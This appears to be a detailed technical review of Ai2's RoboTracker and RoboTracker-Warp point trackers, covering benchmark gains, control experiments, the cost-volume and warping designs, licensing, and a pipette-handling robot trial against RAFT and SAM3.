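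Training on data showing walking people and animals gave the same position accuracy on RoboTrack-Bench as training on robot data. The robot data was ahead by 1.4 points on RGB-Stacking and 0.3 points on RoboTAP, a hint that the motion of people and animals is less suitable for learning to follow a gripper.

An experiment by Harley and colleagues also suggests that AllTracker doesn't depend much on how things move. They trained one version on videos with shuffled frames, which destroys natural motion. Its position accuracy was 56.3, compared with 56.8 for the normal version. The model evidently gets most of its accuracy from matching appearances.

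One possible cause of PointOdyssey's trouble with visibility is its fog and smoke, which hide points only partly and may make the correct label unclear. Another is its use of mesh vertices, which Shao and colleagues had rejected for their own data. PointOdyssey can't be harmful in every setting, because AllTracker's second-stage mix includes it and raised average OA from 88.1 to 90.0. That mix has many other datasets, whereas PointOdyssey filled half of every batch here.

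A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of motion from that of visibility labels. Researchers could train on PointOdyssey's positions without its visibility labels, so the model would learn visibility only from Kubric. AllTracker's training already handles data without visibility labels, since the optical flow datasets have none. If AJ then came close to that of the model trained on robot data, motion would explain little of the difference.

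### The released RoboTracker

For the released model, Shao and colleagues started from the fully trained AllTracker and applied the same recipe, with 10,000 steps on equal parts Kubric and RoboTrack-15M. The gains are smaller than in the main experiment. AJ rises from 62.6 to 63.4 on RoboTrack-Bench, from 81.4 to 83.2 on RGB-Stacking, and by 0.3 on both Kinetics and DAVIS. It falls from 68.5 to 68.4 on RoboTAP.

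Ai2 says in its announcement that RoboTracker improves average AJ across the three robotics benchmarks. The average rises from 70.8 to 71.7, but more than two thirds of the improvement comes from RGB-Stacking, the simulated benchmark.

The gain on RoboTrack-Bench seems repeatable. According to the forum post *Ai2, 실제 로봇 조작 영상용 포인트 추적 벤치마크와 시뮬레이션 학습 데이터 RoboTrack*, Ai2's code instructions give scores of 62.64 for AllTracker and 63.47 for RoboTracker with the re-encoded clips, so the difference is still 0.8.

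No Kubric-only control starts from the fully trained weights, so it is unknown how much of that 0.8 comes from the robot data. The control that starts from the Kubric weights isn't an adequate substitute. That model had just finished 200,000 steps on Kubric and had little left to learn from it. The fully trained model had since spent 400,000 steps on a broader mixture, so returning to Kubric could have helped or hurt it. In the CoWTracker experiment, which did have a control, extra Kubric training accounted for 0.9 of a 2.1-point gain.

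The same gap makes it hard to explain why RoboTracker got worse at judging visibility. Its OA fell from 86.9 to 86.2 on RoboTrack-Bench, and also fell on RoboTAP, Kinetics and DAVIS. AJ still rose on RoboTrack-Bench, probably because position accuracy went up from 75.7 to 76.1.

The robot data could have lowered OA, since few of its points ever disappear and some of its hidden points are mislabeled, but the same data raised OA when the team started from the Kubric weights. Kubric may be the cause, because the AllTracker trained only on Kubric has an OA of 83.9, and 10,000 more steps could have moved the model back toward that level. Forgetting the old mix explains at most part of the drop, because keeping it in the fine-tuning brought OA on RoboTrack-Bench back up only to 86.3.

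The results by source give a further clue:

| Source | Clips | AJ, AllTracker | AJ, RoboTracker | Change in AJ | Change in OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, Franka | 167 | 62.0 | 63.2 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| YAM | 24 | 68.9 | 69.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| SO-100 | 24 | 61.4 | 61.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| EgoVerse, EVA | 25 | 66.2 | 67.4 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| EgoVerse, human | 25 | 62.9 | 62.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Ego-Exo4D, human | 42 | 59.6 | 60.3 | +0.7 | −1.7 |

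OA hardly changed on DROID, which shows the same Franka arm as the training data, and fell most on the videos of people. After 10,000 training steps on grippers and falling objects, the model may have become a little worse at recognising when fingers cover something. The result for the small SO-100 arm fits this explanation less well, but it comes from only 24 clips and may not mean much.

About three quarters of the overall AJ gain comes from DROID, partly because it has more than half of the clips. If all six sources had equal weight, the gain would be about 0.5 points instead of 0.8. A lab with a Franka therefore has a better reason to switch from AllTracker to RoboTracker than a lab that wants to learn from videos of human hands.

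The improvement is easy to see in the example clips that Shao and colleagues chose. RoboTracker keeps points on the right blocks when some of them are hidden, and in a DROID clip it correctly marks as hidden some points that AllTracker still shows as visible. Shao and colleagues also show it losing points on cutlery, a cloth, a marker and a bicycle wheel.

Some of these objects are small, and higher resolution might help track them more than new training data would. Harley and colleagues found that AllTracker's average position accuracy rose from 66.1 with frames of 384 by 512 pixels, the size used for RoboTrack-Bench, to 69.5 with frames of 768 by 1,024. Accuracy on RoboTAP didn't improve, because its original videos are smaller than either size. Most RoboTrack-Bench videos have more detail than the smaller frames preserve, so it would be worth running both AllTracker and RoboTracker on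 them at the higher resolution.

RoboTracker has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the same forum post. Companies can modify it and use it in products, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. AllTracker's MIT licence is similarly permissive.

### Tuning on the test benchmarks

Shao and colleagues made three choices using scores from the same benchmarks they use to report results. They chose which points to track by AJ on RoboTrack-Bench, the share of robot data by average AJ on all five benchmarks, and the number of houses by AJ on the robotics benchmarks. They report no validation set, a separate set of videos for making such choices. Picking the version that scores best on a test favours versions that were lucky on that test, so the winner's score tends to be a little too high.

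The effect must be small for two of the choices. The scores for 10 to 1,000 houses are all within 0.2 points of each other, so choosing the best of them can't have added more than that. Scores also changed little once the robot share reached 25%, as long as some Kubric data remained.

The choice of points is a bigger concern, because it turned a dataset that didn't help into one that added 1.5 points. Matching the points' movement to RoboTrack-Bench also fits the training data to the test, which goes beyond choosing a lucky version. A lab whose videos contain other kinds of motion might see a smaller gain. Shao and colleagues report AJ for the earlier versions only on RoboTrack-Bench, so it isn't clear whether the change also helped on other benchmarks.

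The best reply is that the final data raised scores on all five benchmarks over the control. Nobody matched the data to DAVIS or Kinetics, and a lucky choice on robot videos wouldn't raise scores on clips of people and animals. This reply is convincing for the experiment that starts from the Kubric weights, but weaker for the released RoboTracker, which gained 0.3 points on each of the two general benchmarks and nothing on RoboTAP.

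AllTracker had some of the same advantage. Harley and colleagues made their design choices on a validation set drawn from six of the nine benchmarks in their final results, including DAVIS and RoboTAP. Both teams had tuned their models to those two benchmarks, where RoboTracker's changes are +0.3 and −0.1. Only RoboTracker had this advantage on RoboTrack-Bench, which didn't exist when Harley's team built AllTracker.

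The team could have divided the 307 clips in two, made every choice on one half and reported scores on the other, though halving a small benchmark would have made the scores noisier. Other researchers can run AllTracker and RoboTracker on a benchmark that neither team reports using, such as ITTO, whose videos also have many occlusions and fast movements.

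## RoboTracker-Warp, the larger model

RoboTracker-Warp is CoWTracker after the same short fine-tuning that turned AllTracker into RoboTracker. It has about a billion parameters and finds points differently from AllTracker. Its AJ of 66.0 is the highest on RoboTrack-Bench, ahead of CoWTracker (63.9) and RoboTracker (63.4).

### Cost volumes

AllTracker compares every cell of the query frame with every cell of each of the other frames. The resulting similarity scores form a cost volume, which most recent trackers use in some form. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of cells, so doubling the grid's resolution in both directions gives four times as many cells and 16 times as many scores.

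A frame of 384 by 512 pixels has 3,072 cells if each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, which makes about 9.4 million scores per frame. If each cell covers 2 by 2 pixels, there are 49,152 cells and 2.4 billion scores per frame. Lai and colleagues estimate that a 100-frame video needs 2.3 GB of memory with the coarse grid and about 598 GB with the fine one, far more than a single graphics processor has.

Trackers with cost volumes therefore tend to use coarse grids, and Lai and colleagues argue that this makes them less accurate on thin objects and near edges. The tip of a knife can easily be smaller than an 8-pixel cell. Storing only the features (the lists of numbers that describe each cell) takes much less memory. A pair of feature maps for the fine grid takes 4.7 GB.

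### The warping loop

CoWTracker works on the fine grid without a cost volume. For each point, it looks at only one place in the other frame, the place where it currently estimates the point to be, and then corrects the estimate. Lai and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. A large pre-trained network, VGGT, computes features for all the frames. A second network increases their resolution to one set of features for every 2 by 2 pixels.
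2. The first estimate is that nothing has moved, so the displacement u is zero for every point p in every frame t.
3. The model fetches the features of frame t at the estimated position:

   G_t(p) = F_t(p + u_t(p))

   The position usually falls between grid cells, so the model blends the nearest four.
4. It joins these to the point's features in the query frame, the current displacement and a hidden state h, which carries information from one round to the next:

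   z_t(p) = [G_t(p), F_0(p), u_t(p), h_t(p)]

5. A transformer, a network in which each element can draw on all the others, uses z to update the hidden state. A final layer turns the new hidden state into a correction Δu, and the model adds it to u.
6. The model repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has done five rounds. It then reads the visibility label and a confidence value from the last hidden state.

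The third step is called warping because repeating it for every point bends the features of frame t into the shape of the query frame. If all the estimates are right, the two sets of features line up.

Suppose a point starts at (200, 160) and has moved to (240, 150) in frame 9, but the model's current displacement estimate is (38, −9). The model fetches the features at (238, 151), which nearly match those of the original spot. If the transformer outputs a correction of (2, −1), the model next fetches features at the correct position, (240, 150).

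The model can find a point that has moved far with only one lookup per point in each round, because it looks up every point in the query frame at once and the transformer shares the results. For example, if a knife tip has moved 30 pixels to the right and all estimated displacements are still zero, the lookup for the tip returns features of the table, while the lookup for the spot 30 pixels to its right returns features of the tip. The transformer can match those features with the tip's own and correct the estimate. It also has layers that share information over time, so a clear view in one frame can help in the next.

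Lai and colleagues took the idea from optical flow. *WAFT* had shown that a flow model could replace its cost volume with high-resolution warping, use less memory and still rank first on three standard benchmarks (Spring, Sintel and KITTI). Flow programs used warping long before neural networks, and it has since spread to 3D tracking. *TrackEverything* (2026), by AllTracker's lead developer, Harley, replaces the cost volume with a 3D version of WAFT's lookup and can track every visible point through more than 1,000 frames in 40 GB of memory.

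### Where CoWTracker's accuracy comes from

VGGT, a model for reconstructing 3D scenes from images, processes all the frames together, so its features can reflect how the views relate to each other. Lai and colleagues kept VGGT's first layers fixed and trained the rest along with the tracker on Kubric. They also trained versions with one part changed. The table shows position accuracy, with the Kubric-only AllTracker for comparison.

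| Version | DAVIS | RGB-Stacking | RoboTAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWTracker | 78.0 | 92.8 | 83.4 |
| Without warping (always looks at the original position) | 54.6 | 85.5 | 73.8 |
| One round of correction | 71.4 | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| Features for every 8 by 8 pixels | 74.6 | 91.6 | 82.3 |
| CoTracker's smaller network in place of VGGT | 62.9 | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| AllTracker's tracking method on top of VGGT | 72.0 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
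| AllTracker (Kubric) | 75.2 | 90.1 | 82.2 |

The finer grid helps most on DAVIS and adds only about a point on the two robot benchmarks. VGGT makes a much bigger difference than the grid. With the smaller network, CoWTracker is far less accurate than AllTracker, so warping doesn't provide the same accuracy with less compute.

CoWTracker scores 2.8 to 6.0 points higher than AllTracker's method on top of VGGT, and Lai and colleagues use this result to argue that warping beats cost volumes when both have the same features. Oddly, AllTracker's method does worse on all three benchmarks with VGGT than with its own small network, probably because the combination was a poor fit or needed more tuning. The comparison therefore likely exaggerates the benefit of warping.

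### How much of the gain comes from the robot data

To separate the effect of the robot data from that of extra training, Shao and colleagues again trained a control on Kubric alone.

| Benchmark | CoWTracker | Control | RoboTracker-Warp | Total change | From extra Kubric training | From robot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTrack-Bench | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.0 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| RGB-Stacking | 85.5 | 86.2 | 85.9 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
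| RoboTAP | 70.5 | 71.1 | 71.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Kinetics | 57.6 | 57.9 | 58.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| DAVIS | 66.1 | 65.6 | 65.9 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

On RoboTrack-Bench, the robot data accounts for a little over half of the gain. Averaged across all five benchmarks, the robot data and the extra Kubric training each add about 0.4 points. Differences of 0.3 points or less could be due to chance.

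It's surprising that more Kubric training helped CoWTracker at all, since the same extra training raised AllTracker's RoboTrack-Bench score by only 0.1. Both models had seen about 1.6 million clips in their original training, because CoWTracker trained for 50,000 steps to AllTracker's 200,000 but used batches four times as large.

The explanation may be in the training code. Lai and colleagues didn't release theirs, so Shao and colleagues wrote their own version and say they can't be certain it behaves exactly the same. Any accidental improvement in the new code would raise the control's score too. For example, CoWTracker's original training clips had at most 16 frames. Longer clips in the new code could explain why the control improved on the four benchmarks whose videos average more than 200 frames and got worse on DAVIS, which has short clips. Shao and colleagues don't give the clip length,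 so this is a guess.

Whatever the cause, the control is a fair comparison because it used the same code as RoboTracker-Warp. Without the control, a reader would have credited the robot data with nearly twice its actual effect on RoboTrack-Bench.

The robot data helped CoWTracker less than AllTracker. Adding it to AllTracker's training, starting from the Kubric weights, raised the score by 1.5 points on RoboTrack-Bench and by an average of 1.4 on the other four benchmarks. CoWTracker gained 1.2 points on RoboTrack-Bench but an average of only 0.15 on the others. Most of CoWTracker's gain is on the benchmark that the team used to choose which points to track. Perhaps the data suits RoboTrack-Bench in particular, or CoWTracker had less room to improve on the older benchmarks. Its gain of 0.5 on RoboTAP, whose videos also show real robots, is some evidence that the benefit carries over to other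 robot footage.

On DAVIS, RoboTracker-Warp places points slightly more accurately than CoWTracker (78.9 against 78.4), but its OA drops from 91.2 to 89.9. Because the control's OA also drops, to 89.8, Shao and colleagues attribute the loss to the fine-tuning recipe rather than the robot data.

### Does the robot data help with human hands?

RoboTracker-Warp beats CoWTracker on every source in RoboTrack-Bench:

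| Source | Clips | AJ, CoWTracker | AJ, RoboTracker-Warp | Change in AJ | Change in OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, Franka | 167 | 64.4 | 66.8 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| YAM | 24 | 69.2 | 71.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| SO-100 | 24 | 63.2 | 64.2 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| EgoVerse, EVA | 25 | 66.4 | 69.4 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| EgoVerse, human | 25 | 60.9 | 62.4 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Ego-Exo4D, human | 42 | 59.2 | 60.8 | +1.6 | −1.2 |

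Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains from RoboTrack-15M transfer to other robots and to human hands, even though the training data shows only a Franka arm. But these figures compare RoboTracker-Warp with the original CoWTracker, so they include the effect of the extra Kubric training. Shao and colleagues don't break down the control's score by source.

The missing breakdown could change the conclusion. The 67 human clips improve by an average of 1.6 points. If extra Kubric training raised every source by 0.9 points, the robot data would account for the other 0.7 or so on the human clips. But Kubric training could also have produced the entire 1.6-point gain on those clips and raised the 240 robot clips by about 0.7 points, which still averages out to the control's overall gain of 0.9. The published scores fit both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the robot data improves tracking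 on the human clips at all.

Shao and colleagues' confidence intervals for each source don't settle this, since they are also for the comparison with the original CoWTracker. The team already has the control and the clips, so it could answer the question by publishing six more numbers.

The evidence is better for robot arms. RoboTracker-Warp gains an average of 2.3 points on the robot clips, while the control would average a gain of about 1.2 there even if its whole gain had been on those clips. Most of the robot clips show a Franka arm, so the benefit may not extend to every arm.

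The changes in OA suggest the model learned about visibility mainly for the Franka. OA rises by 1.5 points on DROID, barely changes on the YAM clips and falls on the other four sources. RoboTracker's OA also fell most on the videos of people.

In the example clips, chosen because fine-tuning helped a lot, RoboTracker-Warp does handle hands better. In one, a person pulls a blanket to the edge of a table. CoWTracker labels two points on the blanket as hidden, then jumps to the person's other hand, while RoboTracker-Warp stays on the blanket.

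### Is it the state of the art?

Ai2 describes RoboTracker-Warp as state of the art on four of the five benchmarks, all but DAVIS, where BootsTAPNext leads with 66.6. This is correct for the ten models in the main comparison, but that comparison leaves out a control the team trained only on Kubric, without the robot data. The control has the team's best score on RGB-Stacking, 86.2 to RoboTracker-Warp's 85.9.

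The claim is correct, but published scores can also make it look wrong. On RoboTAP and Kinetics, Lai and colleagues report higher scores for the original CoWTracker than RoboTracker-Warp got, but CoWTracker scored lower when Shao and colleagues re-tested it.

Trackers that the team didn't test would be a better challenge. Shao and colleagues cite TAPNext++, which came out in April 2026, but don't include it in their comparison. Jung and colleagues report its scores on the four older benchmarks. Both teams also tested BootsTAPNext, so its scores show roughly how much their results differ for the same model.

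| Benchmark | RoboTracker-Warp (Shao) | TAPNext++ (Jung) | BootsTAPNext (Shao) | BootsTAPNext (Jung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB-Stacking | 85.9 | 73.4 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| RoboTAP | 71.6 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| Kinetics | 58.0 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| DAVIS | 65.9 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 65.2 |

The teams' scores for BootsTAPNext differ by at most 0.7 points on the two robot benchmarks, so their results can be roughly compared. TAPNext++ scores more than 10 points below RoboTracker-Warp on both. A version of TAPNext++ that takes 512-by-512-pixel frames reaches 66.0 on RoboTAP, still well below RoboTracker-Warp.

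The two teams' Kinetics scores aren't comparable, because their results for BootsTAPNext differ by 4.9 points. But Jung's team got the higher result and still scored TAPNext++ below BootsTAPNext, so TAPNext++ is unlikely to beat RoboTracker-Warp there. On DAVIS, TAPNext++ would probably take first place from BootsTAPNext, which it beats by 1.4 points when the same team tests both. Including TAPNext++ would therefore probably leave Ai2's count at four out of five.

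Nobody has published a RoboTrack-Bench score for TAPNext++. *TAPTRv3* (Qu et al., 2026) also claims state-of-the-art results for a tracker designed for long videos, and Shao and colleagues didn't test that tracker either.

### A billion parameters or 17 million

RoboTracker-Warp has about 60 times as many parameters as RoboTracker. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 2 GB, compared with 34 MB. It scores higher than RoboTracker by 2.6 points on RoboTrack-Bench, 2.7 on RGB-Stacking, 3.2 on RoboTAP, 1.4 on Kinetics and 1.3 on DAVIS. It also predicts visibility more accurately on RoboTrack-Bench, with an OA of 89.0 against 86.2.

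RoboTracker-Warp's advantage over the smaller model is larger on robot videos than on videos of people. It leads by 3.6 points on the DROID clips and 3.0 on the SO-100 clips, but by only 0.5 on Ego-Exo4D. On the human EgoVerse clips, both models score 62.4, slightly below the original AllTracker's 62.9.

Speed matters more than storage when a robot has to react to what it sees. Lai and colleagues report that CoWTracker takes 10.9 seconds to process 200 frames on an H100, or about 18 frames per second. VGGT accounts for 7.9 of those seconds. Fine-tuning doesn't change the design, so RoboTracker-Warp should run at about the same speed. AllTracker's live version handled 58 frames per second, though possibly on different hardware.

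VGGT also compares frames with each other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the video's length. Users can split long videos into chunks, which Lai and colleagues say lowers position accuracy by about 1%. Chunking works for labelling recorded demonstrations, but a robot following a moving object can't wait for a full chunk of video.

Unlike RoboTracker, RoboTracker-Warp has a non-commercial licence, CC-BY-NC 4.0, according to *Ai2, 실제 로봇 조작 영상용 포인트 추적 벤치마크와 시뮬레이션 학습 데이터 RoboTrack*. The CoWTracker weights that Ai2 started from have the same licence. A company that wants to put one of Ai2's two models in a product is therefore limited to RoboTracker.

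### What both models still lose

Shao and colleagues show RoboTracker-Warp failing on the same four clips as RoboTracker, which show the cutlery, the cloth, the marker and the bicycle wheel. In each clip, both models follow a point correctly until the object moves fast, turns, or disappears behind a hand or gripper.

The low input resolution makes small objects harder to track. In a video 1,280 pixels wide, a marker 10 pixels across shrinks to about 4 pixels in either model's input. CoWTracker's fine grid can't recover detail lost in resizing. Shao and colleagues note that trackers can also confuse small objects with the background.

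An object's appearance changes as it turns, and the original spot may rotate out of view. On metal cutlery, reflections also move across the surface as it turns. Lai and colleagues list large changes of viewpoint and strong reflections among the conditions where CoWTracker may fail. Wheels are also difficult because their spokes look much alike.

The results for fast motion are harder to explain. Lai and colleagues found that CoWTracker handles large movements between two frames well. On Sintel, a set of animated film scenes, its error for the largest movements was 46% lower than that of SEA-RAFT, the flow model that Ai2's annotators used. In real videos, fast movement often comes with blur and changes of angle, which may reduce accuracy more than the distance moved.

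Long occlusions are a problem for both designs. RoboTracker's short windows limit it, and Lai and colleagues say that CoWTracker can fail when an object is fully hidden for a long time. RoboTrack-15M also contains few occlusions, which probably contributes to the problem.

Four clips can't show how common each kind of failure is, and AJ mixes the frames after an occlusion with all the others. Jung and colleagues propose a separate score for only the frames after a point reappears. They calculate it for points that were out of sight for at least 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 frames and average the results. On RoboTAP, TAPNext++ gets 52.4, CoTracker3's online version 51.8 and BootsTAPNext 47.1. RoboTrack-Bench would suit this test because 39% of its points disappear and come back.

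Jung and colleagues also tried to train directly for reappearance by shifting training videos sideways and up or down, so that points left the picture on one side and came back on the other, far from where they were last visible. With PointOdyssey as the training data, this raised the RoboTAP score from 50.7 to 52.0. The method needs no new footage, so Ai2 could apply it to RoboTrack-15M, but a 1.3-point gain leaves most of the problem unsolved.

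## The pipette experiment on a real robot

Shao and colleagues tested RoboTracker, the smaller of their two models, on a real robot because benchmark scores don't show whether a tracker is accurate enough for a robot to act on. The robot had to move liquid from one vial to another with a pipette, a common laboratory job. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials using RoboTracker's points, compared with 8 and 5 using two other ways of locating the vials.

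### The task and the robot

The robot takes a pipette from its holder, draws liquid from one vial, dispenses it into another and puts the pipette back. A trial counts as a success only if all four steps work. The pipette and the vials change position between trials, so the robot can't repeat a fixed motion.

The team used one arm of a two-armed YAM robot with a two-fingered gripper. RoboTrack-Bench includes clips of YAM arms, but the simulated videos used to fine-tune RoboTracker show only a Franka arm. The pipette is electronic and takes commands over the network, so the gripper only has to hold it.

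Two cameras record colour and depth at 848 by 480 pixels and 15 frames per second. One is on the robot's wrist and guides the arm when it picks up the pipette and puts it back. The other is on the pipette, pointed down along the tip, and guides the arm to the vials. Each vial has a coloured ring around it, which the program detects instead of the vial. This probably helps, because depth cameras often give wrong readings on clear glass and plastic.

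### Copying one demonstration

A person first steers the robot through the whole task by remote control. The team divides this recording into steps. For each step, they save a key frame, which is the camera's picture at the start of the motion to be copied, and a mask of the object that matters (the pipette holder or a vial's ring). In a new trial, the robot does the following at each step:

1. The arm moves to the position it had in the key frame.
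2. The program compares the live picture with the demonstration and estimates how far the object has shifted.
3. The arm moves by that amount. It then looks again and corrects its position, up to three times.
4. The arm replays the recorded motion, such as lowering the tip into the vial.

Suppose a vial is 30 mm to the left of where it was in the demonstration, and the program's first estimate is 26 mm. The arm moves 26 mm, and the next estimate should be about 4 mm. But if the final estimate is 5 mm off, the tip also comes down 5 mm off, because the robot doesn't use its cameras during the replay (open-loop control).

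Other teams also divide tasks into alignment and replay. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) describes a similar method that keeps correcting until the alignment error falls below a threshold, instead of stopping after a fixed number of looks. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues taught a robot 1,000 household tasks from one demonstration each. The robot succeeded in 78% of 2,000 trials.

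That robot did well at tasks like wiping and stirring, where a small misalignment does little harm. It had trouble putting a plug into a socket, because the replay couldn't correct an error of a few millimetres. Putting a pipette tip into a vial, like inserting a plug, leaves little room for misalignment.

About a fifth of the failures that Dreczkowski and colleagues analysed came from tasks with a held object, which often sat differently in the gripper than it had in the demonstration. The camera on the pipette should reduce this problem, because the tip appears in the same part of the image however the gripper holds the pipette. Lining up the vial in the image therefore also lines it up with the tip. A lab would need a similar camera on every tool it wanted the robot to use this way.

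A robot can also keep tracking points while it moves. *POIL* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tracks points on the held object and steers them along the demonstrated path. When a person twisted a mug in the gripper, the robot still hung it on the rack. But continuous tracking creates more chances to lose the object. The robot hung a real mug in 6 of 10 trials, and the tracker caused three of the four failures.

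### FlowControl

The pipette method builds on *FlowControl* (Argus, Hermann and colleagues, 2020), a method for using optical flow to copy a task from one demonstration. Max Argus is also the second author of the RoboTrack paper.

FlowControl uses a colour and depth camera on the arm. A person marks the relevant object in the demonstration, and a flow model finds the matching pixels in the live picture. The depth measurements turn each match into a pair of 3D positions, p_i in the demonstration and q_i now. The program then looks for the rotation R and shift t that bring the two sets of positions closest together, by minimising

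Σ |R · p_i + t − q_i|²

This is called a rigid fit because it assumes that the object moves without changing shape. The arm moves to undo the difference. Once the live view is close enough to the demonstration frame, the program goes on to the next frame. FlowControl therefore uses the camera throughout the task, unlike the pipette robot.

The robot put a block in a box in 19 of 20 trials, fitted a block into a shape sorter in 8 of 10 and placed a wheel on a screw in 9 of 10. An error of 4 mm was enough to make the last two tasks fail.

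Argus and colleagues traced failures to objects blocking the view and to starting positions too far from the demonstration. Large rotations were especially difficult. At high speed, a single bad flow estimate could move the arm so far off course that later estimates couldn't correct the error.

### RoboTAP

Vecerik, Doersch and colleagues (2023), in *RoboTAP*, replaced optical flow with a point tracker, TAPIR, which they adapted to work on live video. They also removed the need for a person to mark the object. Their program finds the relevant points by comparing three to six demonstrations of the same task:

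1. It tracks many randomly chosen points through all the demonstrations.
2. It divides each demonstration into stages, using the moments when the gripper opens or closes and when a force sensor detects contact.
3. For each stage, it looks for points that end up in the same part of the wrist camera's picture in every demonstration. When the robot reaches for an apple, the apple can start anywhere, but it always ends up between the fingers.
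4. It rejects points that hardly move in the picture. This removes the gripper, which also ends each stage in the same place but was there all along.
5. It sorts all the tracked points into rigid objects according to how they move. The remaining points "vote" for the object they belong to, and the robot follows up to 128 points on the winner.

The last step gives the robot points it can recognise at different distances, because a detail that is clear when the gripper is about to close may be too small to find from farther away.

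To steer, the program compares each point's current position with its target position from the demonstrations. If (u, v) is a point's position relative to the centre of the picture, a small camera movement changes it by approximately

Δu = a − c·u − ω·v

Δv = b − c·v + ω·u

Here a and b stand for sideways movement, c for movement away from the object and ω for rotation around the viewing direction. The program calculates the four values that bring all the points closest to their targets, moves the arm a little and repeats this ten times a second.

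Suppose two points are at (−0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0), and their targets are (−0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The midpoint has to move by 0.2, so a = 0.2. The distance between the points also has to grow from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives c = −0.5. The negative value means the camera should move closer.

The calculation needs no depth measurements, but noise in the tracked points tends to make the camera back away. Vecerik and colleagues correct this by also calculating the movement from the targets to the current points and combining the two results. In simulation, the arm reached the final position in 84% of 480 trajectories with this correction and 61% without it.

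To measure precision, the team had a real robot place a plastic gear on a marked target 90 times, 30 at each of three locations. The average position at each location was 3 to 7 mm from the target's centre, and the spread in each direction was 2 mm or less. RoboTAP also completed longer jobs, such as gluing two blocks together, but the team gave no success rates for them. The team saw failures when the gripper hid the points, the camera was too far away or a similar object was nearby. The arm could also collide with clutter, which the controller couldn't detect.

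RoboTAP uses tracked points to guide the robot through most of a task. It replays only the movements that all demonstrations share, such as the lift after a grasp, when the gripper blocks much of the view. The pipette robot needs only one demonstration, but someone has to mark the objects in it, and the robot ends each step by replaying movements without visual feedback.

### Three ways of estimating the shift

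Shao and colleagues compared three ways of working out how far a vial had moved. All three used the same demonstration, arm controller, replay and number of looks.

**RAFT** (Teed and Deng, 2020) is an optical flow model that compares two images. It starts with an estimate of no motion and refines it over many rounds. In the pipette experiment, it compares the key frame with the live picture. The program reads the flow at the pixels of the vial's ring, adds depth and makes a rigid fit like FlowControl's. It computes the fit with RANSAC, which tries fits to small random samples of the matches and keeps the one that agrees with the most other matches, so a few bad matches have little effect.

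**SAM3** finds objects from a short text description and returns a mask for each one. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a detector combined with a video tracker that keeps a memory of each object's appearance. Shao and colleagues used only fresh detections, without the tracker's memory. At each look, the program calculates the centre of the ring's mask and moves the arm to bring that centre to its position in the demonstration.

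**RoboTracker** also uses SAM3, but only once per vial, when the robot picks up the pipette. After that, it tracks points on the ring through the video. For each correction, it receives a reference frame, up to 14 frames recorded since then, and the live frame. The maximum of 16 frames is the length of one of the model's processing windows. The program then makes the same kind of rigid fit as for RAFT.

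| Method | Pictures used at each look | What it keeps from earlier looks | How it estimates the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Key frame and live picture | Nothing | Rigid fit to matching pixels |
| SAM3 | Live picture | Nothing | Centre of the mask |
| RoboTracker | Reference frame, up to 14 later frames and live picture | Recent video and the identity of the vial | Rigid fit to tracked points |

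The program keeps RoboTracker's points in the fit even when the model labels them as hidden, so the arm can align with a ring that is partly covered. RoboTAP, by contrast, steers using only the 30% of points that its tracker is most confident about.

Since AJ ignores position estimates for hidden points, two trackers with the same AJ could perform quite differently on this task.

When a point is hidden, the camera measures the depth of whatever covers it. The error is small if a sheet of paper lies directly on the ring, but if something covers the ring from several centimetres above, the program would put the point much too high unless RANSAC rejected it. Shao and colleagues don't explain how they handle this.

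### Results

The team moved the vials at random to create 20 layouts and ran each method once on each. In ten of the layouts, something such as a sheet of paper over a vial blocked the camera's view partway through the task. Every method picked up the pipette and put it back in all 20 trials, so their results differed only on the two vial steps.

| Method | Draw, clear view | Dispense, clear view | Both, clear view | Draw, occlusion | Dispense, occlusion | Both, occlusion | All trials |
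|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 5/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 5/20 |
| SAM3 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 8/20 |
| RoboTracker | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 17/20 |

A trial succeeds only if the robot aligns well at both vials, so the totals understate how well the weaker methods do at a single vial. In 40 attempts to reach a vial with each method, the robot succeeded 37 times with RoboTracker, 26 with SAM3 and 16 with RAFT. The robot evidently continued after missing the first vial, because some trials have a failed draw but a successful dispense.

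With 20 trials per method, the success rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 64% to 95% for RoboTracker's 17 successes and 22% to 61% for SAM3's 8 (calculated here; Shao and colleagues give none). The intervals don't overlap, so RoboTracker's lead over SAM3 is unlikely to be luck. The lead is clearest under occlusion, where RoboTracker succeeded in 7 trials and SAM3 in 1. With a clear view, RoboTracker succeeded in 10 and SAM3 in 7, a difference that could easily be chance, as could SAM3's overall lead over RAFT.

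### How each method failed

RAFT worked when the vials were close to their positions in the demonstration and failed when they were farther away. Argus and colleagues had seen the same problem with an older flow model. RAFT's search range helps to explain it. In each round, the model searches up to 256 pixels around its current guess, starting from a guess of no movement. In a picture 848 pixels wide, a vial can easily be outside the first search area. Teed and Deng also list plain surfaces as a difficulty for flow models, and a ring of one colour has little detail to match.

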